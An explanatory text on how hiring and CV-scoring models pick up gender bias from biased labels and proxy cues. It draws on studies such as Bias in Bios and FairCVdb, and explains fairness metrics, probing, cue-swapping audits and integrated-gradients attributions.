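Researchers had already found that deleting names and pronouns leaves proxies for gender behind. In 2019 De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues published *Bias in Bios*, a study of 397,340 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They took the biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They then trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its opening sentence, which stated the occupation.

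The classifiers tended to recognise women less reliably than men in occupations with few women, and the reverse in occupations with few men. A recruiting tool that used such predictions to find candidates could make an existing imbalance worse. When the researchers removed first names and pronouns from the biographies and repeated the test, the gaps became smaller but did not disappear, because the text still contained words such as "husband" and "women", as well as subtler differences in what people wrote about.

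These labels were people's actual occupations, not a recruiter's opinion of them, so the study does not show a model copying a biased score. It matters here mainly as evidence that proxies for gender remain in text after scrubbing. Peña, Serna and colleagues, among others, later used its biographies in experiments on CV scoring.

Other people's descriptions of an applicant can also reveal gender. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, examined 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced names with fixed markers and changed every male word on a long list, from "he" to "fraternity", into its female counterpart. They chose female words over neutral ones such as "they" because neutral words would have disrupted the grammar and left unnatural traces in the text.

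Three language models then learned to predict the applicants' gender from the altered letters, with an accuracy of up to 68%. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because 69% of the letters were for men and a classifier that always predicted "male" would have done slightly better. The researchers therefore gave more weight to macro F1, which counts performance on men and women equally and would be only about 0.41 for such a classifier. They conclude that the models did better than chance, but the accuracy figure isn't directly comparable with results from balanced samples.

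"Emotional" and "humanitarian" were among the words associated with women, but other influential words were about the job. Deleting "research", "leadership" or "anesthesia" was among the changes that most often reversed one model's prediction. Removing such words would hide some of the evidence the letters were supposed to provide.

Alexander and colleagues then masked the most predictive words and, unlike Parasurama and Sedoc, retrained their classifiers. Accuracy fell by at most 5.5% and macro F1 by at most 2.7%, and prediction was still better than chance. The two studies used different documents and deleted different words, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even so, the small drop after retraining is a reason to doubt that testing an already trained classifier on text with words deleted shows how well the deletions hide gender.

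### CVs written by language models

A language model that writes an applicant's CV may add gender cues of its own. *Automating inequality?*, a study published online by the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on November 16, 2026, tested this with 35,280 artificial CVs for 98 occupations in the US. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six models that wrote them: Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, GPT 5.4, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. The average was 60 CVs per model per occupation.

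According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers assigned gender at random in the instructions and kept the other conditions the same. Any systematic difference between the two sets of CVs must therefore come from how the models responded to the stated gender. In real CVs, a difference could also come from men and women having had different careers.

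The models described women more often than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties. Antipov notes that such duties seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a classifier still identified the assigned gender 81% of the time. If half the CVs were for women and no classifier could exceed 81%, a scoring model trained with squared error would retain between 38% and 62% of a recruiter's gender penalty.

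The 81% applies to text that these models produced from the study's instructions, so human-written CVs may reveal more or less about gender. When the researchers gave the models more detail about education and experience, the differences between men's and women's CVs shrank, probably because the models had less to invent. A model may therefore add fewer gender cues when an applicant asks it to polish a complete draft than when they supply only a job title.

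The researchers also had the models score the CVs. In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. In occupations where women hold more than 80%, they were higher by about the same amount. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero, so an audit of the average alone would have missed both effects. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancelling-out explains why earlier studies disagreed.

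Small score differences had a larger effect on who made the shortlist. In a simulated first round of hiring for the occupations with the fewest women, a woman's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. When the researchers stated the applicant's gender, the models also recommended salaries that were 1.6% lower on average for women, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000.

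Two effects contributed to the gap in scores. The models sometimes scored an identical CV differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, an explicit cue. Implicit cues in the wording that the models had chosen for men and women also affected the scores. Removing the gender label from a finished CV would remove only the first effect.

The results also depended on how the researchers indicated gender. When they used male and female first names instead of stating gender, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

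The project has changed since 2024. The plan that Elass (2024) registered as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* called for 45,000 CVs and three conditions, in which the model was told that the applicant was a woman, that the applicant was a man, or nothing about gender. That December, in a seminar abstract with the same title, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that leading models discriminated against women, more strongly in male-dominated occupations. The 2026 study instead found an average gap near zero, perhaps because newer models behave differently or because the tests changed. Both the abstract and the 2026 study found that models write stereotyped CVs, so that result looks more stable than the average gap in scores.

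The researchers instructed general-purpose models to write and score CVs without training them on a particular employer's past decisions, so the gaps came from associations the models already had. For a scoring model trained on a biased recruiter's decisions, the study is mainly useful as evidence about the CVs that the model scores. If a writing tool words men's and women's CVs differently, it gives the scoring model gender cues even when the applicants have done the same work.

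### When a cue is also a qualification

Some cues, such as a first name, a pronoun, an interest in ballet or the name of a fraternity, rarely indicate whether someone can write software. If a screening model gives such a cue weight after accounting for the applicant's skills, the most likely reasons are that the cue is a proxy for gender, class or another personal characteristic, or that the correlation is an accident of the data.

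Other cues describe real experience, like the women's coding society in the earlier example. "Sergeant" suggests that the applicant has led people, and "pediatric" describes medical experience. "Summa", which pointed to women, probably comes from *summa cum laude*, the highest class of honours at many American universities, so deleting it would hurt mostly women.

A cue's relevance can depend on the job. A forklift licence is a qualification for warehouse work but almost irrelevant to programming. Speaking at the Grace Hopper Celebration may be good evidence of expertise, while attending it may be weak evidence. A word list applied to every vacancy can't make these distinctions.

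Verbs and adverbs usually combine a fact with a choice of words. An employer may learn from "greeted" that the applicant dealt with customers, but "served" could convey much the same. "Diligently" adds the applicant's opinion of their own work, and could be cut without losing any fact. The PNAS experiment supports this distinction between facts and wording, because the models produced different wording for men and women from otherwise identical instructions.

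Even among matched CVs from men and women with similar degrees, experience and skills, a word-counting classifier predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.85. Most of the leakage therefore did not come from the broad qualifications used for matching. But the matching was approximate, since a similarity of 0.7 leaves room for real differences in skill, and the dictionary could not capture how well someone had done a job.

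The callback results support the same conclusion. Deleting about 10,000 of the most gender-predictive features didn't make callbacks harder to predict, which suggests that many of them gave recruiters little information that wasn't elsewhere in the CV. Deleting the next 10,000 did make callbacks harder to predict, because some of those words helped to distinguish the applicants recruiters called back, who may have been the stronger ones, from the rest.

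## How do experiments with synthetic CVs isolate the effect of biased labels?

Researchers invent applicants and give each one two labels, an unbiased score and the same score with a penalty if the applicant is a woman. They train one copy of a model on the unbiased scores and a second copy on the penalized ones. Both copies learn from the same CVs with the same settings, so apart from chance differences between training runs, a gender gap that appears only in the second copy must come from the penalty.

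Researchers can't make this comparison with real hiring archives, which contain only the scores or decisions that recruiters gave, not those they would have given without prejudice. An employer could ask a second panel to rescore old CVs with the names removed, but that would add another set of human opinions, and the panel wouldn't know what the first recruiters had learned in interviews. Average scores also can't separate a recruiter's penalty from differences in merit that the CVs don't show, as in the earlier example of women with hidden strengths. Synthetic data avoids this problem because researchers choose both the merit and the penalty.

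Another obstacle is that companies usually keep hiring models and their training data private, as Peña and colleagues noted in 2020. In *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) concluded that researchers had no suitable collection of CVs from people of diverse backgrounds. They built 1,730 synthetic CVs with features modelled on those of donated real CVs.

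Paired labels are also useful outside CV screening. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents a dataset that records both the decision each person deserved and the decision made by people biased against men. Researchers can use it to test how well a supposedly fair algorithm recovers the deserved decisions.

### How FairCVdb was built

Peña and colleagues, as well as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, ran their CV-scoring experiments on FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic profiles. In the first version, released in 2020, each profile had a photograph of a real face and 12 competencies, eight of them for different languages. Peña and colleagues generated the education levels from US census figures without distinguishing between men and women.

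The 2023 version has only three languages, which leaves seven competencies, but adds a name and a short biography. Peña and colleagues took 24,000 real biographies from the *Bias in Bios* collection and matched each to a profile by gender alone, so an experienced surgeon's biography can appear beside a low value for experience.

The biographies cover ten occupations in four sectors:

- media: journalists, photographers and filmmakers
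- law and administration: attorneys and accountants
- health care: surgeons, nurses and physicians
- education: professors and teachers

Each sector has 6,000 profiles, half of them women's. Individual occupations within a sector may not be balanced, so most of the nurses could be women, which could make the word "nurse" a gender cue. But the score depends only on the sector, through a suitability value that measures how well the sector fits the advertised job. The researchers chose these values arbitrarily.

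The unbiased score is a weighted sum:

$$T^U = \sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i x_i + \alpha_S S + \beta$$

Here $x_i$ are the competencies, $S$ is suitability, and the $\alpha$ terms are weights that the researchers set after consulting a recruitment expert. The last term, $\beta$, is a small random number, so two identical profiles can receive slightly different scores.

The following table scores an invented profile for Maria. The possible values come from FairCVdb, but the weights are assumptions, chosen to add up to 1.

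| Feature | Possible values | Maria's value | Assumed weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.2 to 1, in steps of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Recommendation letter | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Availability | 0.2 to 1, in steps of 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Previous experience | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| First language | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
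| Second language | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Third language | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Suitability | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Without the random term, Maria's unbiased score is 0.80. Peter gets the same score if his values match hers, because gender is not in the formula.

To create the gender-biased score, $T^G$, Peña and colleagues applied a "penalty factor" to the women's scores. Their 2020 and 2023 papers don't give its size. Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2020), two of whom helped build the first version of the dataset, describe that version's bias in *Symbolic AI for XAI* as 0.2 added to every man's score and nothing added to women's. This produces the same ranking as subtracting 0.2 from every woman's score. Treated as a penalty, the bias leaves Peter's score at 0.80 and lowers Maria's to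 0.60. With the assumed weights, having no experience would lower her score by the same amount.

The researchers train their models on 19,200 profiles and test them on the remaining 4,800. Both sets are almost perfectly balanced by gender, ethnicity and sector. Since $T^U$ ignores gender and the competencies were generated without regard to it, men and women should have nearly the same distribution of unbiased scores. A large gap between a model's scores for men and women in the test set is therefore an error, whereas in a real applicant pool it might partly reflect differences in qualifications.

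### How to measure the gap

One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution of men's scores with the whole distribution of women's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \int p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,ds$$

Here $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the densities of men's and women's scores at $s$. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It doesn't show which group scored higher, and swapping the two groups can change its value.

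If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, the divergence is $\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their averages. A divergence of 0.320, for example, would then mean that the averages are 0.80 standard deviations apart.

An employer may care more about who reaches the shortlist. If $r_m$ and $r_w$ are the shares of men and women selected, then

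$$\text{selection ratio} = \frac{\min(r_m, r_w)}{\max(r_m, r_w)}$$

Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of disparate impact, meaning that a selection process disadvantages one group. Peña and colleagues explained in 2025 that this is a rule of thumb and does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that matter for the job. This caveat matters little in FairCVdb, because the unbiased scores are balanced between the groups.

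The selection ratio also depends on the length of the shortlist. Suppose the averages are 0.80 standard deviations apart, both distributions are normal, and half of the 4,800 applicants are women. Women then make up 34% of the top 2,400, 24% of the top 1,000 and 12% of the top 100. The selection ratio falls from 0.53 to 0.32 to 0.13, even though the model and its scores don't change. Selection ratios from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the employers in both select about the same share of applicants.

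Neither measure shows whether the model selected the right people. For that, researchers compare the model's shortlist of $k$ applicants with the $k$ best applicants according to $T^U$, and calculate recall for each gender:

$$\text{recall}_w = \frac{\text{women on both lists}}{\text{women among the } k \text{ best by } T^U}$$

If 50 of the 100 best applicants are women and the model shortlists 20 of them, women's recall is 0.40. Equality of opportunity, a common standard of fairness, requires recall to be the same for men and women. But a model that finds only 30% of the best applicants of each gender also meets this standard, so Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys report average recall along with the gap between men and women. An employer with only biased labels can't calculate this recall, because the calculation requires $T^U$.

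### The 2020 experiment with photographs

The KL divergences discussed earlier from the 2020 experiment are evidence that a gender gap requires both biased labels and information about gender. Peña and colleagues also used each network to shortlist 100 of the 4,800 test applicants.

| Labels | Information about gender | Women in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Gender field | 49% |
| Gender-biased | Gender field | 13% |
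| Gender-biased | None | 50% |
| Gender-biased | Face embedding | 23% |
| Gender-biased | Face embedding with gender information removed | 50% |

The first two networks differ only in their labels, so the fall from 49% to 13% measures the effect of the penalty when a model is given each applicant's gender. The other three were trained on the same biased labels as the second but given different information about gender. In a random shortlist of this length, the share of women would typically vary by about five percentage points, so chance could easily explain the difference between 49% and 50%, but is very unlikely to explain 23%.

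The third network had no gender field or photograph, but it could still have learned a gender gap if the competencies revealed gender. Ortega and colleagues report that the dataset's creators gave two of the features some random association with gender to imitate real social patterns. Any such association was evidently too weak to affect the shortlist.

For the last network, the researchers altered the face embeddings with SensitiveNets, a form of adversarial training that keeps the information the face model needs for its main task while making gender hard to predict. Only the embeddings changed, so the recovery from 23% to 50% shows that the gap depended on their gender information.

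The planted bias was large: the network trained on biased labels with a gender field had a KL divergence of 0.452, which for normal distributions corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations between the average scores of men and women. If the penalty was 0.2, scores within each gender had a standard deviation of about 0.21. The weights assumed in Maria's table would give a standard deviation of only about 0.13 if every value of each feature were equally likely. So either a few features with a wide spread dominate the real scores, or the penalty in this experiment was smaller than the 0.2 that Ortega and colleagues report.

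Researchers can also test the effect of the labels by varying the penalty. If the labels cause the gap, it should vanish when the penalty is zero and grow as the penalty does. *FairCVtest Demo* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) describes an interactive tool that lets a user set the amount of bias in the training data, choose the model's inputs and compare the scores of two candidates, but the experiments reported in the paper do not vary the penalty.

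### The 2023 experiment with biographies

In 2023 Peña and colleagues trained a network on the competencies, the biography and an embedding of the photograph. A small recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, turned the biography into numbers, and further layers combined those numbers with the other inputs to produce a score. Applicants' gender was not an input, but the original biographies included pronouns and titles.

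The researchers compared three networks. The Neutral network learned from unbiased scores, and the Biased network learned from gender-biased scores. Both used the original biographies and face embeddings. The Agnostic network also learned from gender-biased scores, but it used scrubbed biographies and face embeddings altered by SensitiveNets. Each network then ranked the 4,800 test applicants.

| Condition | Labels | Biographies and face embeddings | Women in the top 1,000 | Selection ratio | Accuracy of gender probe |
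|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Unbiased | Original | 48.1% | 0.93 | 65.0% |
| Biased | Gender-biased | Original | 27.1% | 0.37 | 89.5% |
| Agnostic | Gender-biased | Gender cues removed | 47.2% | 0.89 | 54.1% |

The Neutral and Biased networks differ only in their labels. The penalty reduced the number of women on the shortlist from 481 to 271, so the Biased network selected about 30% of the men and 11% of the women. The KL divergence rose from 0.019 to 0.320. If the distributions were normal, a divergence of 0.320 would put women at 24% of the top 1,000, close to the actual 27%.

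The network must also have rejected many of the best women. If about 500 of the 1,000 best applicants by unbiased score were women, a shortlist with 271 women could include at most 54% of them. The actual share was probably lower, because some of the 271 may not have been among the best.

Removing the cues almost restored the balance. The Agnostic network shortlisted nine fewer women than the Neutral one, but the number of women in a random shortlist would typically vary by about 14. Training the same network again could also change the result slightly, and the paper gives only one figure per condition. The data therefore do not show a real difference between the two shortlists.

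Measured by KL divergence, which does not depend on the length of the shortlist, the bias is stronger here (0.320) than in the 2020 network with photographs (0.171). The earlier network's shortlist had a slightly lower share of women, at 23%, but the two shares are not directly comparable because that shortlist had 100 places and this one has 1,000.

The experiment can't show how much of the bias came from text, because the photographs also revealed gender. Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment*, trained separate models on the competencies, the biographies and the photographs. With gender-biased labels, the biography and photograph models both favoured men, the photograph model more strongly. The model trained only on competencies gave men and women similar scores.

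The photograph model's behaviour with unbiased labels helps explain this. It gave almost everyone a score between 0.39 and 0.44, as expected, since faces in this dataset contain no information about merit. With biased labels, the model could learn gender from a photograph and use it to predict the scores.

Photographs may therefore account for much of the gap in the 2023 experiment. The Agnostic condition doesn't show whether they do, because the researchers removed gender cues from the text and the photographs at the same time. Testing the biographies alone requires leaving out the photographs, as later experiments did.

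### Removing cues

Comparing two sets of labels shows that the penalty caused the gap, but not which parts of the CV the model used to reproduce it. To find out, researchers can delete a cue, retrain the model on the same biased labels and measure the gap again. If the gap shrinks, the first model depended at least partly on that cue.

If researchers delete a cue and retrain the model but the gap stays the same, the first model may still have used that cue, because the retrained model may be using another cue in its place. Researchers may then have to delete several cues together to see the effect.

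Deleting text can also remove information about merit. A biography in FairCVdb reveals the applicant's occupation, which a model can use to infer the suitability value that forms part of the unbiased score. To measure this loss, researchers can train two models on unbiased labels, one with the cue and one without it, and compare how well each predicts $T^U$. The 2023 experiment did not include this comparison, since its only network without gender cues was trained on biased labels.

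### Probing the model

A probe tests whether a trained scoring network's internal numbers contain information about gender. Researchers run each CV through the network and record the output of one layer. They then train a separate classifier to predict gender from that output, without changing the network.

In 2023 Peña and colleagues used three kinds of classifier to probe the first layer after the network combines its three inputs. The table shows the results from the most accurate, a support-vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. The other two reached 86% and 88% on the Biased network and 52% and 53% on the Agnostic one, so all three show the same pattern.

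A successful probe does not prove that the model uses gender in its scores. The probe identified gender from the Neutral network with 65% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing, yet that network's scores showed almost no gender gap. Some gender information had passed through from the inputs, but using it would not have helped predict unbiased scores.

The probe predicted gender much better from the Biased network than from the Neutral one, although both networks received the same inputs. This fits the explanation that the Biased network kept information about gender because that information helped it predict the penalised scores.

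A probe that performs poorly may also miss gender information that a different classifier could recover. Even the probe's 54.1% accuracy on the Agnostic network is slightly better than guessing. If the researchers tested the probe on all 4,800 applicants, guessing would rarely exceed 51.5%, so the network probably retained a trace of gender information.

### Swapping cues

Researchers can also give a model two versions of the same CV that differ only in a gender cue, such as "he" and "she". The effect of the cue on applicant $i$ is the difference between the two scores:

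$$\text{effect}_i = f(x_i^{\text{he}}) - f(x_i^{\text{she}})$$

The qualifications are the same, so the swapped words must have caused any difference in score. The method doesn't require unbiased labels or access to the model's internal numbers. An auditor who can submit CVs to a commercial system can use this method without knowing how the developer trained the model.

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) applies this design to systems that search for candidates. It pairs each sampled profile with a twin that differs only in pronouns, gendered job titles and grammatical agreement. The dataset's creators acknowledge that their test does not cover names, career breaks or stereotypes about occupations.

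This limitation matters most when the CVs have been scrubbed. Suppose a model trained on scrubbed CVs has learned part of a recruiter's penalty from the cues that remain. These CVs contain no pronouns to swap. If an auditor added "he" to one copy of a CV and "she" to another, the model might score both the same because it had never learned to connect those words with the labels. The test would then show no effect, even though the model still scored women lower on average.

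Swapping more cues would test more of the ways the model could pick up gender, but it can also produce implausible CVs. If an auditor changes "she" to "he" but leaves a women's college in place, the model has probably seen few similar CVs in training, so its score may be weak evidence of how it treats real men. If the auditor also changes the college, the two versions may no longer describe equal qualifications.

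Opposite effects in different occupations can cancel out in the average, as with the score gaps in the PNAS study, so an auditor needs to compare the effects within each occupation too.

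## What happens when a language model is trained on gender-biased scores?

A scoring system can reproduce a large gender penalty from biographies alone. Peña and colleagues showed this in their 2025 paper, *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, using two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They kept both models frozen and trained only a small scoring network on the biased scores, so the experiment shows what a network can learn from existing embeddings, but not how a language model changes when its own weights are trained on biased scores.

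### The scoring system

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on more text. Both models turned each FairCVdb biography into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and the researchers averaged these into a single embedding of 768 numbers. Two small layers, with 300 and 20 units, reduced the embedding to 20 numbers. An output layer then combined these with the applicant's seven competencies to produce a score between 0 and 1.

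The trained layers contain about 237,000 weights, compared with roughly 110 million in BERT. Training made ten passes through the 19,200 CVs in batches of 32, or 6,000 updates.

Gender was never an input, but the biographies appear to have kept their names and pronouns. The paper's sample biography contains the word "her", and the researchers masked names only in a later experiment. These explicit cues are easy to detect in both models' embeddings. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys identified gender from the original biographies with 97% accuracy using RoBERTa and with similar accuracy using BERT. The experiment therefore tests whether a network will use obvious gender cues in text, and provides only weak evidence about subtle ones.

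### The effect on the shortlist

For each language model, Peña and colleagues trained one network on unbiased scores and another on gender-biased scores. Each network then ranked the 4,800 test applicants and shortlisted the top 500. The recall figures compare each shortlist with the 500 best applicants by unbiased score.

| Language model | Training scores | KL divergence | Women in top 500 | Selection ratio | Men's recall | Women's recall | Overall recall |
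|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Unbiased | 0.008 | 51.4% | 0.946 | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| BERT | Gender-biased | 0.310 | 30.6% | 0.441 | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| RoBERTa | Unbiased | 0.012 | 52.2% | 0.916 | 74.0% | 77.2% | 75.6% |
| RoBERTa | Gender-biased | 0.339 | 33.0% | 0.493 | 83.6% | 56.0% | 69.8% |

The paper gives RoBERTa's overall recall with unbiased scores as 75.2%, but its figures for men and women average 75.6%.

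With BERT, training on the biased scores cut the number of women on the shortlist from 257 to 153. The biased network selected about 14% of the men and 6% of the women, a ratio far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. This disparity was an error, since the network found 88% of the best men but only 55% of the best women.

The KL divergence of 0.310 is close to the 0.320 from the 2023 experiment, in which the network also had photographs. The comparison is rough because the two networks processed text differently and used different loss functions, but a network evidently doesn't need photographs to produce a gap of this size.

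It is unclear which language model led to more bias. RoBERTa's network had the higher KL divergence, yet it shortlisted more women. The paper reports one figure per configuration, with no repeated runs or error bars, so differences of a few points between the models may be due to chance. The unbiased networks' slightly higher recall for women may be due to chance too. With about 250 men and 250 women among the best applicants, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly four points.

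The main effect is much too large to be explained by chance. Women's share of a random shortlist of 500 would typically vary by about two percentage points, but the biased scores lowered their share of the models' shortlists by about 20 points with both language models.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found a similar pattern with nine embedding models in 2026. They trained scoring networks on the biased scores and original biographies, then used each network to shortlist 100 applicants. Their percentages imply that the true top 100 contained 49 men and 51 women. Depending on the embedding model, the shortlist included 44 to 48 of those men but only 18 to 24 of the women.

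Two of the nine, fastText and GloVe, give each word the same vector in every context, so a scoring network can learn the penalty even from a simple average of word vectors. The network that found the most women used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, although gender was easier to identify from that model's embeddings than from any other model's. When gender can be identified almost perfectly from every model's embeddings, small differences in leakage seem to matter less than how the scoring network is trained.

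This follow-up includes no comparison networks trained on unbiased scores, and it tests each final network only once. The researchers also chose training settings partly to keep the KL divergence low, so ordinary training might have produced larger gaps.

### Why the biased network misses more of the best applicants

The biased network found more of the best men, but its overall recall fell. Half of the 500 best applicants were women, so the percentages for BERT can be converted into numbers of applicants.

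| Training scores | Men shortlisted | Men who were among the best 500 | Women shortlisted | Women who were among the best 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 243 | 192 | 257 | 199 |
| Gender-biased | 347 | 219 | 153 | 137 |

The biased scores moved 104 places from women to men. The shortlist gained only 27 of the best men and lost 62 of the best women, a net loss of 35 of the best candidates, or 7% of the 500.

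This happens because a penalty on women's scores works like a higher cutoff for women and a lower one for men. The unbiased network had already shortlisted most of the best men, so most of the men who gained places under the lower cutoff were outside the top 500, while many of the women they displaced were in it.

The gender split alone limits how good such a shortlist can be. Only 250 men belong to the best 500, so a list with 347 men must include at least 97 who don't. Even if the network had ranked candidates perfectly within each gender, its recall could not have exceeded 80.6%. Ordinary scoring errors reduced its actual recall further, to 71.2%.

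The women on the biased shortlist were stronger as a group than the men. About 90% of the women were among the best 500 applicants, compared with 63% of the men. With unbiased scores, the figures were 77% for women and 79% for men.

RoBERTa shows the same pattern, gaining 24 of the best men and losing 53 of the best women. So an employer who cares only about the quality of its shortlist also has a reason to remove the bias.

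### What changes inside the scoring network

Peña and colleagues also examined the 300 numbers that the first trained layer of the BERT-based network produced for each test biography. They used t-SNE, a method that tends to place items with similar numbers close together on a flat map. They gave t-SNE no information about gender or labour sector, and coloured the points by both afterwards.

In the network trained on unbiased scores, the biographies clustered by sector, with men and women mixed within each cluster. When the network was trained on biased scores instead, the sector clusters broke up and most biographies fell into two regions, one for each gender. BERT was frozen and produced the same embeddings in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the trained layer.

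This is partly because the competencies enter the network only at the output layer, so the first layer processes only the biography. The useful information in a biography for predicting an unbiased score is the applicant's sector, which determines the suitability value. Gender also helps predict a biased score, possibly more than sector does. With the weights assumed earlier for Maria's CV and a penalty of 0.2, gender would account for about three times as much variation in the scores as sector.

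A t-SNE map is weak evidence of how much information a layer contains. t-SNE preserves closeness between neighbours better than the overall arrangement, so the biased network may have kept a good deal of information about sector that the map doesn't show. The probes from Peña and colleagues' 2023 experiment are stronger evidence of the same kind of change, though that network also used photographs.

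### How integrated gradients works

To find out which words influenced the biased networks, Peña and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score among its inputs. A gradient measures how much the score would change if an input changed very slightly. By itself it can be misleading, because a score that is already close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes, even in an important word. Integrated gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a path from an empty CV to the real one:

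1. Choose a baseline to represent the empty CV. The researchers set the competencies to zero and replaced the text with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space.
2. Create a series of intermediate inputs that move gradually from the baseline to the real CV. Words can't be half present, so the method blends their embeddings.
3. Calculate the gradient of the score for every input number at each step.
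4. Average each number's gradients and multiply the result by the difference between its real value and its baseline value.
5. Add up the results for all the numbers that represent a token.

For an input number $x_i$ with baseline value $x'_i$, the attribution is

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

where $f$ is the scoring model and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real CV. The attributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the real score and the baseline score.

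Suppose a model adds up the evidence in a CV and passes the total through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that keeps scores between 0 and 1. In one CV, the competencies contribute 1.4 to the total and the word "husband" contributes −0.5. An empty CV scores 0.50 and this one scores 0.71. Integrated gradients divides the difference of 0.21 into 0.33 for the competencies and −0.12 for "husband".

Deleting "husband" would raise this applicant's score by only 0.09, to 0.80, because the sigmoid flattens at high scores. A word's attribution is its share of the score, which can differ from the effect of removing the word.

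### The words it flagged

The researchers took the 20 most relevant tokens from each CV and counted how often each token appeared in these lists, separately for men and women in each of the four sectors, which gave eight sets of 30 words. They had first filtered out very common words, as well as adverbs and verbs that carried little meaning, so the sets could miss some of the differences in wording that Parasurama and Sedoc found in real CVs.

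Many of the words described the applicant's sector, which Peña and colleagues took as a sign that the method worked. The sets also contained explicit gender cues, along with several words that the researchers linked to stereotypes:

| Word | Where it appeared | Possible link to gender | Possible link to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| husband | Women in education (BERT) | Most people who mention a husband are women | None |
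| children | Women in education (both models) | Stereotype of women as carers | Teachers work with children |
| family | Women in health care (BERT) and in law and administration (RoBERTa) | Stereotype of women as carers | Family medicine, family law |
| psychology, health | Women in education | Fields associated with women | Subjects taught or studied |
| technology, engineering, economics | Men in education | Fields associated with men | Subjects taught or studied |

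Peña and colleagues accept that "children" is an expected word in education, but point out that it was missing from the men's set. They interpret this as consistent with the stereotype that women are caregivers, and suggest the same reading for "family". They consider "husband" irrelevant to an applicant's sector and a possible proxy for gender.

The job-related explanations are hard to rule out. Peña and colleagues (2023) printed the biography of a woman attorney whose experience includes "family law disputes", so "family" can describe a legal specialty. The education sector combines teachers and professors. If more of the women were teachers and more of the men professors, "children" would appear more often in the women's biographies and "economics" in the men's, regardless of what the network had learned about gender.

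The network also had a legitimate use for such words, because it had to infer the applicant's sector from the biography. A network trained on unbiased scores might give weight to "children" for that reason alone. Comparing word sets from the biased and unbiased networks would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers made word sets only for the biased networks. They also don't report whether each word raised or lowered the score.

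"Husband" is the strongest example because it gives no information about the sector. It is in the set because it was often among the 20 most relevant tokens for women in education, but that doesn't show how much of the penalty it caused. When the researchers masked the flagged words and the names and retrained the networks, the gender gap almost disappeared. The masked words and names together must therefore have supplied most of the usable information about gender, but the experiment can't separate the effect of "children" from that of "she".

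### What fine-tuning could change

If the language model is frozen during training, only the small scoring network learns the penalty. An employer could discard that network, train another on fairer scores and keep using the same language model. Full fine-tuning also updates the language model, so its embeddings could emphasise gender more, and the bias could carry over to other uses of the model.

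Fine-tuning could widen the gender gap more when the frozen embeddings reveal less about gender. Embeddings of the original biographies already reveal gender almost perfectly, so fine-tuning could widen the gap only a little. Gender is harder to predict from embeddings of the scrubbed biographies, and fine-tuning might teach the language model to pick up weak cues that are lost when its outputs are averaged. In the earlier example with a single cue and squared error, raising the accuracy of the gender cue from 77% to 85% would increase the share of the recruiter's penalty that remains in the model's scores from 29% to 49%.

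Developers often fine-tune large models with a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves the original weights unchanged and, as *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) explains, adds small trainable matrices at each layer. A weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared dimension, the rank, limits how complex the change can be. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

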